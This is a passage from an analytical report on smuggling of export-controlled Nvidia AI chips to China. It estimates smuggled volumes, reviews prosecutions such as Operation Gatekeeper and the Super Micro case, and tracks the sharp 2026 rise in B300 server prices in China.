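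A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. Nearly nine-tenths of the listed computing power comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers as delivered, and between none and all of the chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed. Taking the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that the reports are about 80 percent accurate, which lowers the figure to about 153,000.

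- If authorities and reporters have found 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000.
- If they have found 25 percent, it is about 610,000.
- If they have found 10 percent, it is about 1.5 million.

The full simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection therefore accounts for most of the range. The paper is also inconsistent about the detection rate it assumes, giving a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

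The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Most of the method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, and traders can look for customers fairly openly. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later.

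Epoch AI used the CNAS range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and broadly kept its range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. If 75 sellers handled 2,000 chips each, for example, they would sell 150,000. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that visible sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which would raise the total in this example to about 183,000.

The researchers allowed for much bigger sellers from April to July 2025, when Washington had halted exports of the H20. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in those months, almost $400 million of it by one company, Gate of the Era. The resale method's estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

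The two results agree well, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. They also share some evidence, because several of the same brokers appear in both.

Earlier estimates offer less support than they seem to. Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90 percent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. All three estimates therefore depend on the same guess about how many chips a typical Chinese seller handles.

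### Finding a shipment after it has arrived

Detecting a quarter of AI chip smuggling would not necessarily make enforcement more effective than it was against cocaine in the 1980s, when RAND researchers assumed that the authorities seized 20 percent. Most of the detected chips had already reached China.

Epoch AI chose a higher detection rate than would be usual for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender reveals earlier deals. Suppose a broker sends 1,000 chips a month for 20 months and customs officers seize the last shipment. Investigators can work out what was in the other 19 from invoices, bank transfers and phone messages. They have then detected all 20,000 chips, although only 5 percent were seized.

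Five investigations account for most of the known trade:

| Case | Made public | Reached China | Stopped | Pleas and charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | 1,776 chips | More than $50 million in chips and cash | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed | 2025 | Unknown; at most about 50,000 chips | No reported seizure | Under official scrutiny in December 2025 |
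| Super Micro | March 2026 | At least $510 million worth, allegedly | No seizure in the charges | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man at large |
| Keelung | August 2026 | 74 servers, allegedly | 56 servers | Nine people charged |
| Earthmade | October 2026 | More than $300 million worth, allegedly | No seizure in the charges | One man charged |

### Operation Gatekeeper

The network that shipped AI chips as "adapters" bought them inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, according to court documents described by The Wire China. His first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. He told Lenovo they were for an American customer, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew them from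 New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

The next order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips. The buyer was a Hong Kong logistics company, but Hsu named an AI company in Thailand instead. In February 2025, BIS agents stopped the first shipment in Atlanta.

Hsu then began using a group of warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors say that workers there covered Nvidia's name with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company, and that the chips left for Canada. In May someone told BIS about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents quietly took the chips away. The smugglers thought thieves had stolen them. An associate offered an undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return, and the group paid. On 28 May it sent three trucks to collect the goods, and BIS then openly detained them.

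Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI reports that Hsu's plea deal gives the number of chips that reached China as 1,776.

The U.S. Department of Justice says it seized $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. At about $23,000 a chip, the average price in Hsu's orders, that would buy some 2,200 chips, so agents may have stopped about half of the chips the network handled. They did so because of an airport inspection and a tip. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant acted out of goodwill and that BIS had no way to pay for such reports.

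### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who worked as a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that, at their direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Many allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China.

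Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no exact figure for the rest, but the indictment alleges that most of the servers the company ordered ended up there. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, nearly six times what Grunewald and Aird thought all the cloud-company fronts together could smuggle in a year.

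The buyer allegedly used fake servers to pass at least one inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real servers had already left for China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

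Inspectors can't tell a good replica from a real server by counting boxes and reading labels. Switching on a random sample would be a much harder test to fake, though it takes longer and needs enough power at the site.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant.

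The plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's role or how many servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. That hold probably did more to stop deliveries than the arrests did.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within a few years. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that American and Singaporean officials were examining whether it had passed chips to China. The suspicion arose largely because Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it surveyed Megaspeed's sites.

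The missing 50,000 make up two-fifths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. They might be in China, or they might have been in storage or in transit to another site when Nvidia checked. If none of them went to China, the simplified estimate of 610,000 H100-equivalents falls to about 435,000.

The other evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any particular chip crossed the border. Senator Cotton's office published a letter in October 2025 that cites a report of near-empty offices and of American officials finding controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The boxed chips had not yet gone to China, but they weren't serving cloud customers either. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

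### The Keelung and Earthmade charges

The Taiwanese case has the most exact figures. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 B300 servers, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). They allege that 74 servers, worth about $37 million at US prices, reached China. The other 56 never left Taiwan, so 43 percent of the known total was stopped.

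One defendant is an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors describe as the key figure in releasing the chips. Two others worked for Super Micro, which says its cooperation with the authorities led to their arrests. Company staff are supposed to visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end servers, but some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information to get around the controls. As in the American Super Micro case, some of the accused worked for the sellers. This makes checks at the point of sale less reliable, because the person approving an order may be part of the scheme.

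In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, a California computer dealer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) quotes an FBI official who says that Lui sold to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lui's company, Earthmade, received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

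In one deal, Lui allegedly paid $7.6 million for 27 servers and sent them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. If the other servers cost the same and held eight chips each, Earthmade moved about 8,500 chips.

Earthmade was not on Epoch AI's list in April. It appeared six months later, which supports the assumption that the list was incomplete, but one new case isn't enough to estimate how much is still missing.

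### A rough seizure rate

Gatekeeper is the only one of these cases with a seizure announced before the end of 2025. If agents seized 2,200 chips and smugglers delivered about 466,000, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined, the seizure rate was about 0.5 percent. At the low end of the estimate, 211,000 chips, it was about 1 percent. Officers may have seized other shipments without announcing them, but even if they seized ten times as many chips, the rate would be only about 4.5 percent at the median estimate.

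This calculation leaves out sales that never happened. In a second American case from March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of planning since 2023 to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to Nvidia, they failed its checks and received no chips from it. Such refusals may have blocked far more chips than customs officers did, but nobody publishes a count of them.

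### Have the routes changed?

The countries on the known routes differ from case to case. The table also includes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never completed a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that it was a front for exports to China between September 2023 and November 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the scheme delivered 400 A100s.

| Network or source | Shipments | Places on the way to China |
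|---|---|---|
| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | Malaysia, Singapore |
| Janford Realtor | 2023–2025 | Malaysia, Thailand |
| Super Micro | 2023–2025 | Taiwan, an unnamed country in Southeast Asia |
| C4ADS trade records | 2023–2025 | Vietnam, India, Malaysia, Hong Kong |
| Gatekeeper, first load | November 2024 | Singapore, Hong Kong |
| Gatekeeper, after Atlanta | February–May 2025 | New York area, Canada |
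| Keelung | Charged in 2026 | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; some direct |

Court documents show that the Gatekeeper network changed its methods in response to interdiction, a clear case of displacement. Agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, and within about three months the same people were sending chips by another route with new labels.

The apparent move from Malaysia and Singapore to Indonesia is less certain. Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on chip smuggling in the summer of 2025, after which Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia. The Keelung defendants allegedly sent 50 of their 74 delivered servers through Indonesia. The B300 is a recent chip, so these shipments are probably later than most of the others, which is consistent with smugglers avoiding Malaysia and Singapore after the crackdown. But this is only one network, and Grunewald and Aird had already listed Indonesia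 as a likely route in 2023, so smugglers may have used it for years before anyone investigated.

They named ten likely transit places. Seven now appear in the table, counting India, Vietnam and Taiwan. The Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing, perhaps because smugglers avoid them or because no investigator has published a case there.

C4ADS searched trade data from Southeast Asia and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. In earlier work with the New York Times, it had found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan. These findings cover places that the American prosecutions don't mention. But a search of trade records can find only chips that were declared as chips, so it would miss any shipped as "adapters".

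The $13.4 million that C4ADS found over three years is less than 3 percent of what prosecutors say the Super Micro network moved in a few weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings can show that a route exists, but not whether it carries more than another route or whether its traffic has grown.

The five countries in the November 2026 licence rule don't exactly match the known smuggling routes. Brazil is on the list but doesn't appear in any of the cases here, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have evidence that it hasn't published. India, Japan and Canada appear in the cases but aren't on the list. BIS has kept the option of adding countries, and it says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

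### Have new networks replaced the old ones?

Earthmade, Janford, the Super Micro network and the group in the Thai case all allegedly began shipping in 2023, and Megaspeed started importing that year too. They operated at the same time, so none of them can have formed to fill a gap left by arrests in 2025 or 2026. The arrests came in sequence, first in the Gatekeeper case, then in those of Super Micro, the Keelung group and Earthmade.

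This overlap limited what any one investigation could achieve. While agents were emptying the New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, the Super Micro network was allegedly sending China goods worth about ten times everything seized in Gatekeeper. Buyers who lost their chips in New Jersey could turn to smugglers who were already in business.

Some of the people around Gatekeeper may also have carried on. The group chat that organised the relabelling had 20 to 30 members, according to The Wire China, but prosecutors charged only three people. Two lots of Nvidia chips reached the New Jersey warehouse from a supplier in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu. Grunewald told the publication that many smugglers seem to be opportunists, perhaps with an ordinary trading company, who notice how profitable the chips are. If so, small operators should be easy to replace, unlike a server company co-founder who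 can steer billions of dollars in orders.

Chinese purchasing records show that buyers could still get restricted chips after the Gatekeeper seizures. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. They often bought the chips as part of large orders for many products from regional resellers without an established Nvidia licence. For example, a state research institute bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

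Costello (2026) found a wider network of 374 companies and organisations in more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. The network included military units, defence universities, shell companies and commercial middlemen. Costello concludes that the export controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the Chinese military. Nvidia disputes that the military needs its products and says China has more than enough chips of its own for military use.

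Neither set of records proves that smugglers had replaced the broken networks. Many of the chips listed are old models. An A100 bought in 2025 may have entered China before the first controls in October 2022, and the A800, a version made for the Chinese market, was legal to export until late 2023. The chips could have come from a reseller's stock or another buyer. A purchase of 56 chips is also weak evidence of whether a large developer could still get thousands.

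The records show that demand continued and that many middlemen were ready to serve it. It is harder to establish whether anyone can take over the largest networks, because the evidence emerges late. Investigators announced the Earthmade charges about two years after the last payments described in them. With a similar delay, a network that started after the Super Micro arrests in March 2026 might not become public until 2028.

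## The 2026 crackdown and the price of an Nvidia server in China

Traders in Shenzhen quote new prices every week, so prices are the earliest indication of how the market reacted to the 2026 arrests. At the end of 2025, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China. By late November 2026, sellers were asking the equivalent of 20 million yuan or more.

Restricted chips were fairly easy to get before the 2026 crackdown. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes a 2024 Financial Times finding that some Chinese data centres rented out banned Nvidia chips for less than American data centres charged. In mid-2025 Gate of the Era was selling racks of B200s for about 50 percent more than they cost in the United States, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*.

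### B300 prices since late 2025

Reuters, citing industry sources, reported the prices for late 2025 and April 2026 in a story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The June price comes from Financial Times interviews with traders, summarised in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The best source for August to October is *倒卖B300*, an investigation of server brokers by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price for early November. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) repeats the prices the Washington Post found later that month.

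| Date | Price in China | In dollars | US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $570,000 | $500,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1 million | $550,000 | The Standard |
| June | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | $400,000 | OODA Loop |
| Early August, delivery in 8–12 weeks | 9.1 million yuan | $1.35 million | $550,000 | Caijing |
| 8 September, delivery in 4–8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan | $1.5 million | $550,000 | Caijing |
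| September, immediate delivery | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | $550,000 | Caijing |
| 10 October, immediate delivery | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | $550,000 | Caijing |
| Early November | about 19 million yuan | $2.8 million | | Downing |
| Late November | 20–23 million yuan | $3.0–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | Shalev |

The table converts prices at 7 yuan to the dollar up to June and 6.7 after that. The Financial Times gives a lower US price than Reuters, perhaps because the two asked about different configurations or discounts. The difference matters most for late 2025, when a Chinese buyer was paying about 14 percent more than an American based on Reuters' US price, but 43 percent more based on the Financial Times'.

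### Quotes, contracts and failed deals

Nearly all of these are asking prices, and in Shenzhen asking prices often don't lead to a sale. Caijing followed a trader who flew there in August and spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. One evening the trader went to a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, all of them middlemen. Restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon operators had joined the trade, many with little idea of what they were selling.

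Brokers can make demand look larger than it is. If one developer wants ten servers and twenty brokers each pass on the request, sellers may think buyers want 200.

Some offers were fraudulent. A supposed buyer sent the trader faked bank records as proof of funds. In a related market, an intermediary fled abroad with more than 8 million yuan that a company had paid for memory chips. Honest deals also fell through. One broker visited three Hong Kong warehouses in September and counted at least four B300 servers, along with older Nvidia models. The client wanted restricted AMD servers instead, but the parties argued over tax and then couldn't get the payment through the bank. A mainland trading company eventually took over the deal, and the broker earned nothing.

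Rising prices also gave sellers a reason to break their contracts. Suppose a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and the market price reaches 13 million before it arrives. The seller can pay the buyer a 30 percent penalty, or 2.1 million, sell the server to someone else and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. The trader told Caijing that servers available for immediate delivery had come onto the market through defaults like this.

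The contract dated 8 September is better evidence than a quote, although it doesn't prove that the seller delivered. Its price of 10.3 million yuan, including tax, was about a third below what sellers were asking for immediate delivery that month. A buyer willing to wait and to trust the seller could apparently pay much less. Even so, the contract price was more than two and a half times the price in late 2025.

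The November quotes are less certain. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the markup at five to six times the US price. But resellers told the South China Morning Post that they had long since run out of B300s, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang, 2026). Vendors may be taking orders for machines they don't have, so very few sales could have been completed at $3 million.

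### How many losses the price gap would cover

The gap between American and Chinese prices limits the share of shipments that smugglers can lose and still break even. At Reuters' US prices, this limit was about 12 percent in late 2025 and 45 percent in April 2026. At a US price of $550,000, it was 64 percent for the September contract and more than 80 percent for the late November quotes.

Those percentages don't mean that enforcement was stopping 80 percent of shipments. At that rate, smugglers would have to buy five servers to deliver one, and officers would have seized 40,000 servers for every 10,000 that reached China. Those 40,000 servers would be worth about $22 billion at US prices, and no government has announced seizures close to that size.

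If smugglers instead lose 5 percent of their servers and sell the rest for $3.2 million each, they take in an average of $3.04 million per server sent. After paying $550,000 for each server, they have about $2.5 million left for transport, bribes, tax, profit and compensation for risk.

Ordinary middlemen get little of this money. The trader in Shenzhen hoped for a fee of about $5,000 a server. A broker who says he moved two B300s from Japan in the spring lost money because he didn't know what they were worth. Caijing reports that the large profits went to transit companies outside China, which can get the machines. These profits seem to come from scarcity rather than to be compensation for lost servers.

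Tax also lowers the ceiling, because importers normally pay 13 percent value-added tax on goods entering the mainland from Hong Kong. If the 4 million yuan price in late 2025 included this tax, the seller kept only about $506,000, barely more than the US price Reuters reported. In that case, smugglers must have lost almost nothing in transit or bought their servers for less than $500,000.

The ceiling also assumes that a server is worth only what Nvidia's partners charge for it. By November a B300 chip rented for about $7 an hour in the United States, so an eight-chip server could earn roughly $1.5 million in three years before electricity and other costs. A company that can legally buy a server for $550,000 gives up much of that income if it sells the server to a smuggler, so it may ask for more than it paid.

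### Why the price rose

Demand for AI computing was growing everywhere. The hourly rent for a B300 rose 70 percent, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from the New York company Liquid Compute, reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Rents are a better measure of demand than US server prices, because a shortage of new servers can lengthen waiting lists instead of raising prices.

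The same 70 percent rise would have taken the Chinese server price from 4 million yuan to 6.8 million, about its April level. Other rental data also show a much smaller increase than in Shenzhen. Spot rents for the B200 rose 28 percent between May and November, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, while the Chinese price of a B300 server more than doubled.

Chinese demand may have grown faster than American demand. According to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard, Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from 5 percent in March 2025 to 32 percent a year later. But growing demand doesn't by itself explain a fivefold price rise. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers roughly tripled the computing power they delivered between 2024 and 2025. Buyers were still paying only a moderate premium then. Bringing in more servers must have become harder in 2026.

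Reuters' sources blamed the price rise mainly on the crackdown. They said that prices had been climbing since early 2026 and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. They linked the scarcity to the American charges against Super Micro's co-founder in March. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* adds that Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which cut off the routes that traders had relied on. Prices rose fastest between August and October, around the time of the Keelung charges on 24 August. That timing is consistent with the crackdown being the cause, but speculators were also crowding into Shenzhen by then.

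Enforcement didn't tighten everywhere. Shalev reports that the Commerce Department had reassigned export-control agents to the security detail of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

Chinese customs also contributed to the shortage in the spring by blocking H200s that Washington had approved. Some buyers who would have taken an H200 presumably looked for a smuggled B300 instead. But the blocked shipments don't explain the autumn price increase. Nvidia had begun lawfully sending small numbers of chips to China by early September, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026), and the B300 price rose fastest at about that time. The H200 is a weaker chip, so its arrival may have done little to satisfy buyers who wanted Blackwells.

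Long delivery times were another cause. By late November, new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited by the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. Smugglers compete with lawful customers for the same machines, so they would have had trouble expanding even if nobody had been arrested.

The price of older machines also suggests a general shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. Many of these servers were already in China, where American agents can't seize them. Their owners were charging more because buyers had few alternatives, not because the machines had become riskier to smuggle.

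The crackdown is therefore the most likely reason that smugglers could not keep up with demand, but the price would have risen much less if demand had been flat or B300s had been plentiful. The evidence for the crackdown's role is mostly its timing and the claims of traders, who benefit when buyers believe that supplies are running out.

### The November rule on remote access

Two further restrictions came too late to have caused most of the increase. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to reserve at least 51 percent of their service for non-Chinese customers. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, says the condition applies to new contracts. A week later the US government announced its rule on remote access. By then a B300 server cost about $2.8 million in China, so roughly 85 percent of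 the increase since late 2025 had already happened.

Some sellers may have anticipated the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the announcement that the rule was coming. But anticipation could explain only a few weeks of rising prices.

Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips they couldn't import, using suppliers in Southeast Asia. A rule now requires exporters to have a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the export controls through data centres in other countries.

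The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for single chips. A B300 performs 14,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, for a score of 56,000, so about 214 of them, or 27 servers, reach the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

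Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports, so the rule's full effect may not appear before then. The rule also leaves at least one gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

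Rental prices moved in opposite directions after the announcement. In China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10 percent in about two weeks, according to Fang, because customers who could no longer get computing power abroad looked for it at home. Liquid Compute's index, which had peaked at $7.72 at the end of October, fell to $7.19 by 24 November. The company's chief executive said data centres in Asia had spare capacity and were trying to rent it to Americans.

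The American decline had other causes. SemiAnalysis found that B300 rental contract prices fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly drop for most types of contract. Wallstreetcn's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis attributed this to three new sources of supply. The rule left about 300 megawatts of capacity open to new tenants, but Nvidia's partners were adding more than 600 megawatts and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents were falling only for smaller clusters and still rising for large ones with fast connections.

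The rise in Chinese rents is better evidence of the rule's effect because new American data centres can't explain it, but this evidence comes from only two weeks of prices.

### What buyers did instead

In April, renting a B300 server cost a Chinese company as much as 190,000 yuan a month. Buying one for 7 million yuan and using it for three years cost about the same, at 194,000 yuan a month before electricity. At 21 million yuan, the middle of the late November range, ownership over the same three years costs about 583,000 yuan a month, roughly twice the American rent on Liquid Compute's index.

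Rental indices differ widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied B300 rent of $10.85 an hour on 28 November, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's. But even at that rent, a server would earn only about $2.3 million in three years. A buyer who pays $3 million or more must be unable to rent enough machines, expect to use the server for longer, or hope to resell it at a higher price.

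Renting also suits large technology companies that don't want restricted hardware on their own books. One investor told Caijing that she and her partners had built a data centre in Guizhou province with H100, H200 and B300 machines and rented all of it to a big internet company. She most regretted not buying more servers when they were cheap.

Other buyers settled for weaker hardware. Resellers told the South China Morning Post that customers who wanted a machine immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. Tom's Hardware reports that some companies modified gaming cards to run AI models. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell workstation card also barred from export to China, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 by June.

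Chinese chips may eventually take much of this demand. Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR in March and sells it mainly for running trained models. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's output was still limited at midyear and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Reuters later reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers. President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years. Anyone who pays $3 million for a B300 server now would lose most of that money if such sales brought the price close to the American level.

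### Overseas servers for resale

The November rule left some data centres with servers they had bought for Chinese customers. Sellers were offering thousands of B300s, according to CNBC reporting cited in Stan (2026), *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the rule directly caused the surge in offers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply.

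Some operators may be under financial pressure to sell. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks had paused loans for related projects. They also cite a Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

These machines could become a new source for smugglers. An operator in Malaysia who paid $550,000 for a server could sell it in Shenzhen for perhaps five times as much. A smuggler who buys it second-hand also avoids the checks that Nvidia and server makers run on new orders, which the original buyer has already passed. The 300 megawatts of capacity looking for tenants would power about 21,000 B300 servers, or 170,000 chips, if none of the electricity went to cooling, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 for all the chips smuggled in 2025.

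Most of this hardware may never reach China. Lawful demand is strong enough that a seller can probably find a legal buyer, and companies with American headquarters can take delivery in the five newly restricted countries without a licence. Nvidia and BIS also know which data centres ordered the machines. Inspectors could start by checking whether the operators that lost Chinese tenants still have their servers on site. No reports have yet shown that any of these servers went to China, but the rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December.

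### How many servers still reach China

Price reports don't include sales figures, so estimates of quantity have to come from other sources. SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip used 1.75 kilowatts, as in a B300 server, that would be about 860,000 chips, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis may include cooling in its total and many of the chips are older models that use less power.

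The public evidence is trade data. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia, while China lists it as a Taiwanese product. The gap therefore shows that servers are reaching China through other countries, but it doesn't show that all of them are restricted.

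Nanos and colleagues found that the average value of servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped in 2026 to between $350,000 and $450,000, close to the price of an AI server. They put the trade at about $11 billion or more for the year. At $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. The real number of AI chips could be much lower, since the data also include ordinary servers. It could also be higher, because the data exclude servers that smugglers label as something else or move without going through customs.

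A flow of 220,000 chips would be somewhat below Epoch AI's median for 2025 but well within its range. It would mean smuggling continued on a large scale during the crackdown. But an annual total can't show whether deliveries dropped after the March arrests or whether smugglers rushed servers in before the November rule.

More servers could have arrived in 2026 than in 2025, even at the higher price, if demand grew enough. If the price rose fivefold and the elasticity of demand were −0.5, as in many studies of drugs, buyers would take about 55 percent fewer servers, all else equal. But if their demand at any given price had also grown a little more than twofold, they would buy as many as before. Three Chinese developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and the following February and March. The resellers' lack of stock, however,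 suggests that fewer servers arrived, at least for B300s at the end of the year.

The increase in cost is much better established. A cluster of 256 servers, with as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, would have cost about $146 million at Chinese prices in late 2025. The same cluster would have cost nearly $400 million at the September contract price and about $800 million at the late November quotes. An American company could buy the same machines for around $140 million.

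## What the cases share and how AI chips differ

AI chips share some features with the goods targeted in every earlier campaign, but none is a close match. The table compares seven of these campaigns with the trade in Nvidia chips. Entries such as "easy" and "hard" are judgements based on how each trade responded to enforcement.

| Case | Suppliers | Cost of a lost shipment | Replacing a network | Traceability | Buyer | Substitutes | Lasting effect |
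|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Many | Low near the source | Easy | Very low | Millions of users | Other drugs | None visible in prices |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | A few factories | Small next to the drug's price | Easy | Sales records | Illegal laboratories | Other legal tablets | Mostly gone in 18 months |
| Heroin in Australia, 2001 | About six | A fifth of the selling price | Hard | Very low | Regular users | Other drugs | At least six years |
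| Arms for the Houthis | Iran and many parts dealers | About $1 million for small arms | Easy | Some, from parts | Armed movement with a state sponsor | Local assembly | None visible |
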